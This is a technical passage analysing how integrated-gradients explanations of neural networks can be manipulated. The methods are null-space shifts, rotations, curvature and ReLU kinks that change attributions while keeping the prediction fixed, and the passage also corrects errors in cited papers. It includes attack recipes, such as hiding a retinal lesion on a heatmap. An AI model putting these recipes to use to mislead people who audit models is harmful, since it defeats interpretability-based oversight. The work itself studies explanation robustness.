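Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions", but many heatmaps discard both. Ghorbani and colleagues, for example, take absolute values and rescale them so that every map adds up to one, whatever the model's score. A reader who has only the rescaled map cannot recover the original total, and so cannot check completeness.

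Rescaling can hide an attack. In the three-feature example, the original attributions $(1, 1, 0)$ are rescaled to the map $(0.50, 0.50, 0)$. With $c = 10$, the attack changes the map to $(0.90, 0, 0.10)$, which is easy to see. With $c = 100$, the signed attributions change far more, to $(9.9, -8.1, 0.2)$, but the map is $(0.54, 0.45, 0.01)$, almost the same as the original. The second feature now lowers the score by 8.1 relative to the baseline, but the map still shows it as a major contributor and doesn't indicate the direction.

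Rescaling can also make a feature look fainter on the map even though its attribution has not changed. If an attack changes the attributions from $(1, 1, 1)$ to $(10, -8, 1)$, the sum remains 3 and the third attribution remains 1, but the third feature's share of the total absolute attribution falls from 33% to 5%. An attacker could use this to hide a lesion in a retinal photograph by creating large attributions elsewhere that cancel each other out. On a map that shows signs and uses a fixed scale, the lesion would look the same as before.

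## Inputs that the first layer cannot tell apart

Simpson and colleagues keep the output exactly the same by calculating the new input from the network's weights instead of searching for it. They described the method for integrated gradients in a 2024 conference paper and extended it to other explanation methods in March 2025.

### Adding what the network discards

The first layer of a typical network multiplies the input by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a list of constants $b$. Each row of $W$ holds the weights of one first-layer neuron. The rest of the network, $f$, receives only the result, so $F(x) = f(Wx + b)$. If a change $u$ satisfies $Wu = 0$, then

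$$W(x+u) + b = Wx + b ,$$

and the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before. These changes form the null space of $W$, written $\ker W$. It has $n - \operatorname{rank} W$ dimensions, where the rank is the number of rows left after dropping every row that is a combination of the others. A shift in the null space preserves all the logits and all the probabilities, so the attack works the same way whichever of them the explanation concerns.

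To find the effect on IG, compare the old line from the baseline with the new one. At the fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the two lines differ by $\alpha u$, which is also in the null space. The first layer therefore gives the same result on both lines at every $\alpha$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $F$ is $W^\top \nabla f(Wx + b)$, which depends on the input only through that result. So the gradients match all the way along, and the average gradient $\bar G$ does not change. Only the displacement changes:

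$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x+u) = (x_i + u_i - x'_i)\,\bar G_i = \mathrm{IG}_i(x) + u_i\,\bar G_i .$$

Shifting the baseline by $-u$ instead would have the same effect on the attributions.

The function $F(x) = (x_1 + x_2)^2$ has this form. Its first layer is a single neuron that adds the two features, so $W = (1 \;\; 1)$ and the null space consists of the shifts $(s, -s)$. At the input $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the average gradient is $(2,2)$. Moving the input to $(1+s, 1-s)$ keeps the output at 4 and gives

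$$\mathrm{IG} = (2 + 2s,\; 2 - 2s).$$

The attributions are $(2.06, 1.94)$ when $s = 0.03$, $(4, 0)$ when $s = 1$, and $(8, -4)$ when $s = 3$.

### Which explanations are within reach

For a fixed model and input, this method can produce exactly the attributions $\mathrm{IG}(x) + u \odot \bar G$ with $u$ in the null space. These form a flat set (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) with at most $n - \operatorname{rank} W$ dimensions. It can have fewer, because shifting a feature whose average gradient is zero does not change the attributions.

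In the example above, the set is the line of all attribution pairs that add up to 4, so the attacker can reach every pair that completeness allows. This is no longer true if we add a feature with its own neuron, as in $F(x) = (x_1 + x_2)^2 + x_3$. At $(1,1,1)$ the attributions are $(2,2,1)$. The null space now consists of the shifts $(s, -s, 0)$, so the attacker can reach $(2+2s, 2-2s, 1)$ but never $(1,1,3)$, even though it also sums to 5.

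A first layer with a single neuron always gives the attacker full freedom, provided none of its weights is zero and the average gradient is not zero. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, derive the attributions of such a model. If the neuron's weights are $w$, and $w \cdot (x - x')$ is not zero, then

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)\,\frac{(x - x') \odot w}{w \cdot (x - x')} .$$

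The average gradient is therefore $\bar G = c\,w$ for some number $c$. Suppose the attacker wants the target attributions $T_1, \dots, T_n$, which add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

1. Shift each feature by $u_i = (T_i - \mathrm{IG}_i(x)) / (c\,w_i)$. The division is possible because neither $c$ nor $w_i$ is zero.
2. The neuron's value changes by $w \cdot u = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i (T_i - \mathrm{IG}_i(x))$. Both sets of attributions have the same sum, so this is zero and the output stays the same.
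3. The new attribution of feature $i$ is $\mathrm{IG}_i(x) + u_i\,c\,w_i = T_i$.

Logistic regression, a standard model for credit scoring, has this form. So in principle, for any set of attributions with the right total, there is an application that gets those attributions and the same score as the original. The changes needed to produce it may be absurd, such as making income negative.

Because the average gradient $\bar G_i$ is fixed, a budget of $\varepsilon$ per feature lets attribution $i$ change by at most $\varepsilon\lvert\bar G_i\rvert$. The permitted range of the inputs adds another limit. If the baseline is black and pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, each pixel's displacement from the baseline also stays between 0 and 1, so the attribution of pixel $i$ must lie between 0 and $\bar G_i$. An attacker can therefore shrink or enlarge the attribution but cannot reverse its sign.

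Image files usually store 256 levels per colour, and rounding a shifted pixel to the nearest level changes its value by up to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rounded shift is generally no longer in the null space, so the output is only approximately the same.

### Rotations and the symmetry group

Simpson and colleagues describe the attack in terms of symmetries. A symmetry of a model is a transformation of the input that never changes the output. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, give the example of moving a cat by one pixel, which should not affect the probability that the image contains a cat. Applying two symmetries in a row gives another symmetry, and so does undoing one. A set of transformations with these properties is called a group.

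The null-space shifts form one such group. A second group contains the invertible matrices $g$ with $Wg = W$. Multiplying the input by one of them doesn't change the first layer's output, because $Wgx = Wx$. For integrated gradients, Simpson and colleagues mostly use the rotations and reflections in this group, which also preserve lengths. For instance, if the first layer has one neuron that adds up three features, any rotation about the direction $(1,1,1)$ keeps the sum the same. A third of a turn takes $(1,2,3)$ to $(3,1,2)$.

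To generate rotations of any size, they use the matrix exponential, defined by the series

$$\exp(tA) = I + tA + \frac{t^2A^2}{2!} + \frac{t^3A^3}{3!} + \cdots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every input alone. One can picture it as a long sequence of tiny steps, in which the matrix $A$ gives the direction of motion at each point and $t$ is the total time. If $WA = 0$, then multiplying the series by $W$ removes every term except the first, so $W\exp(tA) = W$ and the output is preserved for all $t$. If swapping the rows and columns of $A$ also reverses its sign, the result is a rotation.

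The attacker then has to choose $t$ small enough for the budget. Simpson and colleagues show that it is sufficient to have

$$\lvert t\rvert \le \frac{1}{\lVert A\rVert}\log\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert x\rVert} + 1\Big).$$

If $A$ and $x$ both have norm 1 and the budget is 0.03, any $t$ up to about 0.0296 will do.

An attacker can use a shift to reach any input that a rotation or reflection $g$ would give, because $Wgx = Wx$ means that $gx - x$ is in the null space of $W$. The attributions therefore follow the same formula with $u = gx - x$. Rotations and reflections are more restrictive than shifts because they preserve the distance from the origin. For $(x_1+x_2)^2$, the only one that preserves the first layer's output, other than the identity, is swapping the two features. At $(1,1)$ the swap has no effect, whereas a shift can produce any pair of attributions that adds up to 4.

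The 2025 paper's recipe for rotations also contains an error. Simpson and colleagues set $A = \frac12(xy^\top - yx^\top)$, where $y$ is in the null space but $x$ can be any vector, and their pseudo-code uses the input itself as $x$. This gives $WA = \frac12 (Wx)y^\top$, which is zero only if $x$ is also in the null space or $y$ is zero. For example, if $F(x) = x_1$, the input is $(1,0)$, $y = (0,1)$ and $t = 1$, the recipe rotates the input by half a radian to about $(0.88, -0.48)$, and the output falls from 1 to 0.88. The recipe for shifts, which scales a null-space vector to fit the budget and adds it to the input, is correct.

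### When the attributions do change

Simpson and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that rotation attacks fail for a zero baseline and work for every other baseline. The function $F(x) = x_1 + x_2$ is a counterexample for the zero baseline. Swapping the features changes both the input and its attributions from $(3,1)$ to $(1,3)$, while the output stays at 4. The swap is a reflection, which the paper's definition allows, but a true rotation also works. With $F(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, the third of a turn described above changes the attributions from $(1,2,3)$ to $(3,1,2)$.

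The proof treats the attack as a rotation of both the baseline and the direction along which IG measures attribution. Rotation leaves a zero baseline unchanged but still changes the direction. When the attack swaps two features, the first has the attribution that the second had before. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that this happens whenever rearranging the features changes neither the model's output nor the baseline. They consider it the correct behaviour for an explanation because the attributions follow the values to their new positions.

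IG also preserves symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the model's output, and the features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, then they get equal attributions (Lerma and Lucas, 2021, *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*). This property applies to $(x_1+x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$, but it does not prevent a shift to $(1+s, 1-s)$ from changing the attributions, because the two input values are then different.

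Some symmetries in the two groups, besides the identity, leave IG attributions unchanged. For $F(x) = x_1$ with a zero baseline, moving the input from $(1,1)$ to $(1,5)$ is a shift in the null space, but the attributions are $(1,0)$ before and after. This contradicts a corollary in the 2025 paper, where Simpson and colleagues state that every symmetry in the two groups except the identity is a successful attack on IG. It also contradicts the 2024 paper's statement that null-space shifts work for any baseline.

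The corollary follows from a theorem with the extra assumption that, for a random direction and baseline, the attribution along that direction changes with probability one. This assumption holds for $F(x) = x_1$, since the attribution along a direction that mixes the two features does change. But an explanation consists only of the attributions along the feature axes, and those do not change. The correct condition, which follows from the formula for shifts, is that the explanation changes if and only if the shift moves at least one feature with a nonzero average gradient.

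The attack never works against SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, although Simpson and colleagues claim that it does. Adding a null-space vector to the input leaves the gradient at every noisy copy unchanged, so the average is the same for the same noise. They extend their claim to a version of LIME, a method that fits a simple model around the input, by using a proof that its explanations equal SmoothGrad's. But if the explanations are equal, the attack fails against this version of LIME too. IG is vulnerable because it multiplies the average gradient by the displacement.

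### How large the change can be

For a model whose slope never exceeds $L$ in any direction, Simpson and colleagues prove that an algebraic attack within the budget $\varepsilon$ changes the attribution along any direction by at most

$$\big(2\lVert x - x'\rVert + \varepsilon\sqrt n\big)\,L .$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, this bound shrinks only to $2\lVert x - x'\rVert L$, so it allows a large change in the explanation even when the input hardly moves. The derivation adds the largest possible sizes of the old and new attributions, and does not use the fact that both have the same average gradient.

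That fact gives a much tighter bound. The change in feature $i$'s attribution is exactly $u_i\bar G_i$, which is at most $\varepsilon L$ in absolute value. For $F(x) = x_1 + x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, $L = \sqrt 2$. With a budget of 0.01, the published bound is 4.02, but the largest change a null-space shift can cause is 0.01. Simpson and colleagues write in their conclusion that a multiple of $\varepsilon$ limits the effect of their attacks. This follows from the exact formula but not from their inequality.

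### Experiments on small networks

The 2024 paper is purely theoretical. For the 2025 paper, Simpson and colleagues trained two-layer networks on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), the Wisconsin breast cancer data (tissue samples), and network traffic from mobile phones, which the model classifies by operating system. In all three networks, the first layer has fewer neurons than the input has features.

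| Dataset | Input features | First-layer neurons | Smallest possible null space | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 768 dimensions | 96.1% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 16 | 14 dimensions | 96.8% |
| Network traffic | 20 | 8 | 12 dimensions | 97.3% |

The MNIST example started with an image of a 5 and added increasing amounts of a null-space vector built to look like a 3. The network still classified the image as a 5, but the IG heatmap differed more from the original as more of the vector was added. For a tumour classified as malignant, the attack raised the importance of mean radius, mean perimeter, mean texture and worst area from low to high. The third example was a traffic flow that the network identified as Android. The attack also changed the explanations from SHAP, another attribution method, for the tumour and the traffic flow.

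These examples show that the method works on trained networks, but the changes to the inputs were not necessarily small. The budget for MNIST was $\varepsilon = 1$ on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, which is enough to turn any image into any other. The shift for the traffic flow also had a size of 1. Simpson and colleagues show one example from each dataset and do not estimate how much an explanation typically changes at a given budget.

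Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, used the null space to hide images from people, not to change explanations. Their MNIST network has 32 neurons in its first layer and a null space of 752 dimensions. They combined the null-space part of one image with a faint version of the part of another image that the network responds to. One result looks like a 7 to a person, but the network classifies it as a 2 with 99.9% confidence.

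Li and Short did not compute attributions, but the formula for shifts indicates that IG would multiply the average gradient for the hidden 2 by displacements that come mostly from the visible 7. The heatmap could then appear to explain the visible digit, which has no influence on the classification.

### How often the condition holds

If the first layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the rank of $W$ must be less than $n$, so a null space exists. If it has at least as many outputs as inputs, a null space exists only if $W$ happens to have rank less than $n$. The first layers in the experiments above were narrow enough to guarantee a null space. A first layer of 32 neurons on the 30 breast-cancer features would almost certainly have had none.

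Simpson and colleagues (2025) also describe the null-space attack for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, but they do not check whether the first layer of such a network usually has a null space. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced ResNet, a widely used convolutional network that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Its first layer applies 64 filters at 112 by 112 positions, according to the architecture table in *Transfer Learning for Action Unit Recognition* (2018), so it produces 802,816 outputs, more than five for each input value.

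For a single filter on a greyscale image, Li and Short prove that almost every choice of weights gives the highest possible rank. A 3 by 3 filter without padding turns a 28 by 28 image into a 26 by 26 one, so its null space usually has 108 dimensions. But a shift that leaves the whole layer's output unchanged must be in the null space of every filter, and with several filters usually only the zero shift is. Their proof does not cover ResNet's first layer, which has three colour channels and skips every second position. Even there, a nonzero shift could leave the output unchanged only through an unusual coincidence among the 64 filters.

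Vision transformers are more varied. They cut the image into square patches and apply the same linear layer to each patch. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values, and one of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, calculated the size of the null space in several pretrained models:

| Model | Patch size | Inputs per patch | Outputs per patch | Null-space dimensions per patch |
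|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 |
| ViT-small | 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In ViT-small with those patches, the null space of the whole image has 75,264 dimensions, exactly half the number of input values. The first layer of ViT-base has as many outputs as inputs for each patch, so its two null-space dimensions per patch come from the trained weights, not the architecture.

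Newer models follow the same pattern. *Lightweight Distillation of SAM 3 and DINOv3 for Edge-Deployable Individual-Level Livestock Monitoring* (2026) reports that the smallest vision transformer in Meta's DINOv3 family has 384 outputs for each 16 by 16 patch and the largest has 4,096, so only the smallest is certain to have a large null space. The mid-sized models that *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares, including OpenAI's CLIP, all have 768 outputs and patches of 14 or 16 pixels a side, so none has fewer outputs than inputs. The null-space attack is therefore mainly a concern for small models and models with large patches.

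Even in those models, the attack cannot move attribution from one patch to another. Let $u_p$ be the part of the shift within patch $p$, and $\bar G_p$ the average gradient there. The layer processes each patch separately, so $u_p$ must be in the null space of the patch's own weights. The average gradient $\bar G_p$ is a combination of the rows of those weights, so it is perpendicular to $u_p$. The attribution changes within the patch therefore add up to $u_p \cdot \bar G_p = 0$. A null-space shift cannot change an explanation that gives one signed total per patch. It can still change a heatmap of absolute values, because positive and negative changes within a patch no longer cancel.

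An attacker may also find exact shifts in a network without a null space. In a ReLU network, a shift that affects only inactive neurons, whose output is zero, goes unnoticed by the later layers. Consider

$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 3)$$

with a zero baseline and the input $(1,1)$. The two neurons have different weights, so $W$ has rank 2 and its null space contains only zero. But the second neuron is inactive along the whole line from the baseline to the input. The shift $(s, -s)$ keeps it inactive as long as $s$ stays below 1.5, so the output remains 2 while the attributions change from $(1,1)$ to $(1+s, 1-s)$. A larger shift activates the second neuron, and then the average gradient changes as well.

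## Curvature and kinks along the path

A tiny perturbation can change the attributions a lot only if it changes the average gradient $\bar G$, which a null-space shift leaves unchanged. In a smooth model, the gradient changes gradually, and curvature measures how fast. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only at the kinks.

### The first-order change

Take a smooth model and perturb the input by a small $\delta$.

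1. At the fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input, the new line is $\alpha\delta$ away from the old one.
2. The gradient there changes by approximately $\alpha H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives $\partial^2 F/\partial x_i\partial x_j$, at the point on the old line.
3. Averaged over the line, the gradient changes by approximately $\bar H\delta$, with

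$$\bar H = \int_0^1 \alpha\, H\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

4. The changed displacement adds $\delta \odot \bar G$, so in total

$$\mathrm{IG}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{IG}(x) \approx \delta \odot \bar G + (x - x') \odot (\bar H \delta).$$

In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) obtain the same derivative while developing a method for measuring how pairs of features interact. Their derivation requires continuous second derivatives, which networks built from sigmoid or GELU functions have and ReLU networks lack.

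To keep the score the same, the attacker must choose $\delta$ at right angles to the gradient at the input, so that $\nabla F(x) \cdot \delta = 0$. This single condition leaves $n - 1$ independent directions. Integrating the derivative of $\alpha\nabla F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$ from 0 to 1 gives $\nabla F(x) = \bar G + \bar H(x-x')$, so the changes in the attributions add up to $\nabla F(x)\cdot\delta$, which is zero, as completeness requires. For larger perturbations, curvature changes the score by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, and the attacker must correct this with a small extra step along the gradient.

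The three-feature model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c(x_1-x_2)x_3$ shows how large the second term can be. With $c = 100$ and a zero baseline, the input $(1,1,0)$ has attributions $(1,1,0)$ and gradient $(1,1,1)$. The perturbation $\delta = (-0.01, -0.01, 0.02)$ is perpendicular to that gradient. This model's Hessian is constant, so $\bar H$ is half of it, and $\bar H\delta = (1,-1,0)$. The formula predicts a change of $(0.99, -1.01, 0.02)$. The exact attributions at the new input are $(1.98, 0, 0.02)$, a change of $(0.98, -1, 0.02)$. The second feature loses its entire attribution, although no feature moved by more than 0.02 and the score is still exactly 2.

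The factor $\alpha$ appears because both lines start at the baseline and gradually move apart, so curvature has almost no effect near the baseline and counts fully at the input. If the curvature is the same all along the line, the second half contributes three quarters of $\bar H$. In the brightness experiment by Sundararajan and colleagues, most scores had levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness. The first fifth of the line has only 4% of the total weight, so curvature there, where the score does most of its rising, adds much less to IG's fragility than the same curvature near the input would.

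Even so, IG can change at an input where the plain gradient does not. Janizek and colleagues discuss a network for the XOR function, whose score is high when exactly one of two binary features is on. The score is flat around all four inputs, so the Hessian there is zero and a small perturbation doesn't change the plain gradient. But the score bends between those inputs, so $\bar H$ can be nonzero.

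Wang and Kong use the first-order change to bound the worst case. They combine both terms of the formula into one matrix, the derivative of the attributions with respect to the input. If the attributions change linearly within the budget, a perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ changes them by at most $\xi\varepsilon$, where $\xi$ is the matrix's largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In tests on three image datasets with budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, at most 6.2% of the perturbed images exceeded this bound. This only weakly supports the linear approximation, because the perturbations came from a standard attack on predictions, and most would have stayed well under the bound whether or not the approximation was accurate.

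### Why more features make a model more sensitive

Ghorbani and colleagues use the Hessian to explain why explanations are so fragile in high dimensions. A perturbation changes the plain gradient by about $H\delta$. Their simplest model is a single neuron, $S(x) = g(w\cdot x)$, with weights $w$ and a smooth function $g$. Its gradient is $g'(w\cdot x)\,w$ and its Hessian is $g''(w\cdot x)\,ww^\top$, so every partial derivative changes by the same relative amount:

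$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = (w\cdot\delta)\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)} .$$

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker raises every feature with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every feature with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. All the contributions to $w\cdot\delta$ are then positive, so they add up in the same neuron to $\varepsilon(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|)$. If $w$ has length 1 and its entries are equal in size, this sum is $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the sum is 0.3 with 100 features and 11.6 with 150,528.

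This growth depends on how one measures the perturbation. If the budget limits its Euclidean length, $w\cdot\delta$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon$, however many features there are. Ghorbani and colleagues also assume that the input has a fixed length, which weakens their argument. In an input of length 1 with 150,528 features, a typical value is about 0.0026, so a change of 0.03 per feature would be large compared with the values themselves. The argument works better when the features keep their normal size, as pixels do at higher resolutions, and the positive and negative terms in $w\cdot x$ cancel enough to keep the sum moderate.

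Wang and Kong's bound depends on dimension in the same way. When the budget applies to each feature separately, their simplest bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt n$, which is 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. They warn that a bound this loose can be meaningless, and derive a tighter one from the individual entries of the matrix. Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

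The single neuron is a poor example of an attack on an explanation, because the same perturbation also changes the prediction. The attacker makes $w\cdot\delta$ as large as possible, which also changes the score the most. If the attacker keeps the score fixed by choosing $w\cdot\delta = 0$, the right-hand side of the formula is zero and the gradient doesn't change. Even if the score is allowed to change, all the partial derivatives change by the same factor, so the relative importance of the features stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues measure relative importance in their experiments, so this perturbation has no effect by their measure.

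With several neurons, the attack becomes possible. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues consider the two-layer network $S(x) = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j\cdot x)$, where the weight vectors $w_j$ are at right angles to each other. The gradient changes by

$$\sum_j v_j\, g''(w_j\cdot x)\,(w_j\cdot\delta)\,w_j .$$

The gradient changes most along a single $w_j$, but the score rises fastest along a mixture of all the $w_j$, so the two directions generally differ. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude from measurements on 1,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset that the directions can even be at right angles.

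Moving along one $w_j$ still changes the score, because it changes that neuron's contribution. But the attacker can keep the score the same by raising one neuron's contribution and lowering another's by the same amount. Suppose the two neurons respond to different halves of the features, each with equal weights and a weight vector of length 1. The attacker can then change each $w_j\cdot\delta$ by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/2}$, so the sensitivity still grows with the number of features even when the score has to stay the same.

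### How sharply the surface of equal output bends

The inputs with a given score form a surface in input space, and an attacker who keeps the score fixed has to move along it. The gradient is at right angles to this surface, so a short move can change the gradient's direction a lot only if the surface bends sharply.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for networks that replace ReLU with a smooth function,

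$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac1\beta\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer softplus comes to ReLU and the more sharply it bends at zero, where its second derivative is $\beta/4$. Their Theorem 1 concerns the part of the surface within some chosen distance of an input $p$. It assumes that this part is connected and that the gradient's length never falls below some positive minimum there. Then, for any other input $p_0$ on the same part of the surface,

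$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d(p,p_0).$$

- $n(p)$ is the normalised gradient, which is the gradient divided by its length. Dividing by the length does not affect the relative importance of the features.
- $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature in absolute value. Principal curvatures measure how fast $n$ turns per unit of distance along the surface. On a circle of radius $r$, for example, the curvature is $1/r$.
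- $d(p,p_0)$ is the length of the shortest route from $p$ to $p_0$ that stays on the surface.
- $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights and on the minimum length of the gradient.

The proof first shows that the size of the Hessian is at most $\beta\tilde C$, where $\tilde C$ comes from the layer weights. The surface's curvature equals the Hessian restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient, so it is at most $\beta\tilde C$ divided by the gradient's minimum length, which gives $C$. Adding up how far the normalised gradient can turn along the shortest route gives the theorem.

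Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so the theorem is informative only when $\beta C\,d(p,p_0)$ is below 2. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound goes to infinity, so the theorem sets no limit for ReLU networks. The bound is also weak where the score is nearly flat, because dividing by a short gradient makes $C$ large. Dombrowski and colleagues note that a curved surface can make $d(p,p_0)$ much longer than the straight-line distance. Two inputs that look almost identical could then be far apart along the surface and have very different explanations.

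### From the plain gradient to IG

Theorem 1 covers only the plain gradient. IG also uses gradients at points between the baseline and the input, and most of these points are not on the surface of equal output. Even if two inputs have the same score, the points halfway from the baseline to each input can have different scores. A surface that is almost flat near the input therefore doesn't guarantee that IG is stable.

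The bound on the Hessian does carry over, because it holds at every point of input space, including every point on both lines. Since the lines are $\alpha\lVert\delta\rVert$ apart and the average of $\alpha$ is ½,

$$\lVert \bar G(x+\delta) - \bar G(x)\rVert \le \tfrac12\,\beta\tilde C\,\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

This version uses the straight-line distance and needs no minimum length for the gradient, but it too becomes infinite for ReLU.

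*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites theoretical and experimental evidence that IG is close to the product of gradient and input in deep ReLU networks. The two are exactly equal if the baseline is zero and the layers add no constants, because the gradient is then the same at every point on the line. When the plain gradient jumps in such a network, $\bar G$ jumps by the same amount, so the averaging in IG does not reduce the jump.

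### A kink that runs along the path

A model with two features is enough to show this. With a zero baseline, take

$$F(x) = 9\max(x_1,x_2) - 4(x_1+x_2).$$

A small ReLU network can compute this function, which has its kink on the line $x_1 = x_2$.

1. At the input $(1.01, 1)$, the score is $9 \times 1.01 - 4 \times 2.01 = 1.05$. At $(1, 1.01)$ it is also 1.05.
2. On the line from the baseline to $(1.01, 1)$, the first feature is always the larger one, so the gradient is $(5, -4)$ all the way. The attributions are $(5.05, -4)$.
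3. On the line to $(1, 1.01)$, the second feature is always the larger one and the gradient is $(-4, 5)$. The attributions are $(-4, 5.05)$.

Each feature moved by 0.01, the score stayed exactly the same, and each attribution changed by 9.05. In the first explanation, $x_1$ is the only reason for the positive score and $x_2$ lowers it, and in the second their roles are reversed.

The perturbation swaps the two feature values, and Crabbé and van der Schaar consider it correct for attributions to follow swapped values. But the jump doesn't depend on the swap. The input $(1.005, 1.014)$ also has a score of 1.05, and its attributions are $(-4.02, 5.07)$.

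To see how large the jump can get, replace 9 by $K$ and 4 by $(K-1)/2$:

$$F_K(x) = K\max(x_1,x_2) - \frac{K-1}{2}(x_1+x_2).$$

The score is $1 + s(K+1)/2$ at both $(1+s, 1)$ and $(1, 1+s)$. Moving from one input to the other changes each attribution by $K + s(K+1)/2$, which is always more than $K$. In the table, the perturbation gets smaller as $K$ grows, so that the score is the same in every row.

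| $K$ | Change per feature, $s$ | Score at both inputs | IG at $(1+s, 1)$ | IG at $(1, 1+s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.01 | 1.05 | (5.05, −4) | (−4, 5.05) |
| 99 | 0.001 | 1.05 | (50.05, −49) | (−49, 50.05) |
| 999 | 0.0001 | 1.05 | (500.05, −499) | (−499, 500.05) |

Each ReLU network has its own upper limit, but no limit holds for all of them, however small the perturbation.

### When IG is continuous

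*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists continuity as a desirable property of explanations, meaning that nearly equivalent inputs should have nearly equivalent explanations. It measures violations by the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, and shows that the plain gradient of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ jumps at the kink. In the example with $K = 9$, the IG attributions change by 18.1 in total while the input moves a distance of 0.014, a ratio of about 1,280. With $s = 0.001$ the ratio is about 12,700, and it keeps growing as $s$ shrinks.

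A function is Lipschitz continuous if this ratio has a finite upper bound. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) uses this property to define a robust attribution method. Lundstrom and colleagues prove two results about whether IG is Lipschitz continuous.

The first is that IG can fail to be Lipschitz continuous if the model contains ReLU or max functions. Their counterexample is $\max(x_2-x_1,\, x_1-x_2) = |x_1-x_2|$ with a zero baseline. The first feature's attribution is −1 at $(1, 1+s)$ and 1 at $(1, 1-s)$. (The paper swaps these two signs, which doesn't change the gap between them.) The gap is 2 for every positive $s$, so IG is discontinuous at $(1, 1)$. The score is $s$ at both inputs, so the counterexample also meets the conditions for an attack that preserves the output, though Lundstrom and colleagues don't present it as one.

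The model in the table is a scaled version of this counterexample plus a linear term:

$$F_K(x) = \frac K2\,|x_1-x_2| + \frac12(x_1+x_2).$$

Because IG is linear in the model, the scaling turns the gap of 2 into a gap of $K$. The linear term contributes almost nothing to the jump, but it keeps the score close to 1 so that the example resembles a real prediction.

The second result covers smooth models. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the partial derivative with respect to feature $i$ never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, and the feature's permitted values span a range of width $r_i$. Then the attribution of feature $i$ changes by at most

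$$\Big(M + \frac{r_i L}{2}\Big)\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

The term with $M$ accounts for the change in displacement, and the term with $L$ accounts for the change in the average gradient. The factor of ½ is again the average of $\alpha$.

Replacing the ReLU in the kink example by softplus with $\beta = 100$ makes this bound finite. For $K = 9$, the constants are $M = 5$ and $L = 450$. If the features range from 0 to 1.01, the bound for moving from $(1.01, 1)$ to $(1, 1.01)$ is 3.28. The actual change in each attribution is 2.18, compared with 9.05 for the original model. For deep networks, Myana and colleagues note that constants like $M$ and $L$ are generally intractable, so the result usually guarantees continuity but doesn't give a useful numerical bound.

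Despite the counterexample, IG for a ReLU network is continuous at any input where the line from the baseline crosses the kinks only at isolated points. At any point on the line that is not on a kink, a small enough perturbation leaves the gradient unchanged. The gradient changes only in short stretches around the crossings, and these stretches shrink with the perturbation. IG can jump only if part of the line runs along a kink, which requires the kink's flat surface, extended if necessary, to contain the baseline. A different baseline can therefore remove the jump.

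IG can still change very quickly if the line crosses a kink at a shallow angle. Suppose a first-layer neuron with weights $w$ has its kink at the fraction $\alpha^*$ of the line. A small perturbation moves the crossing by about

$$\alpha^*\,\frac{|w\cdot\delta|}{|w\cdot(x-x')|} ,$$

as a fraction of the line. As with smooth curvature, a kink near the input counts for more than one near the baseline. The denominator is small when the line runs almost parallel to the kink.

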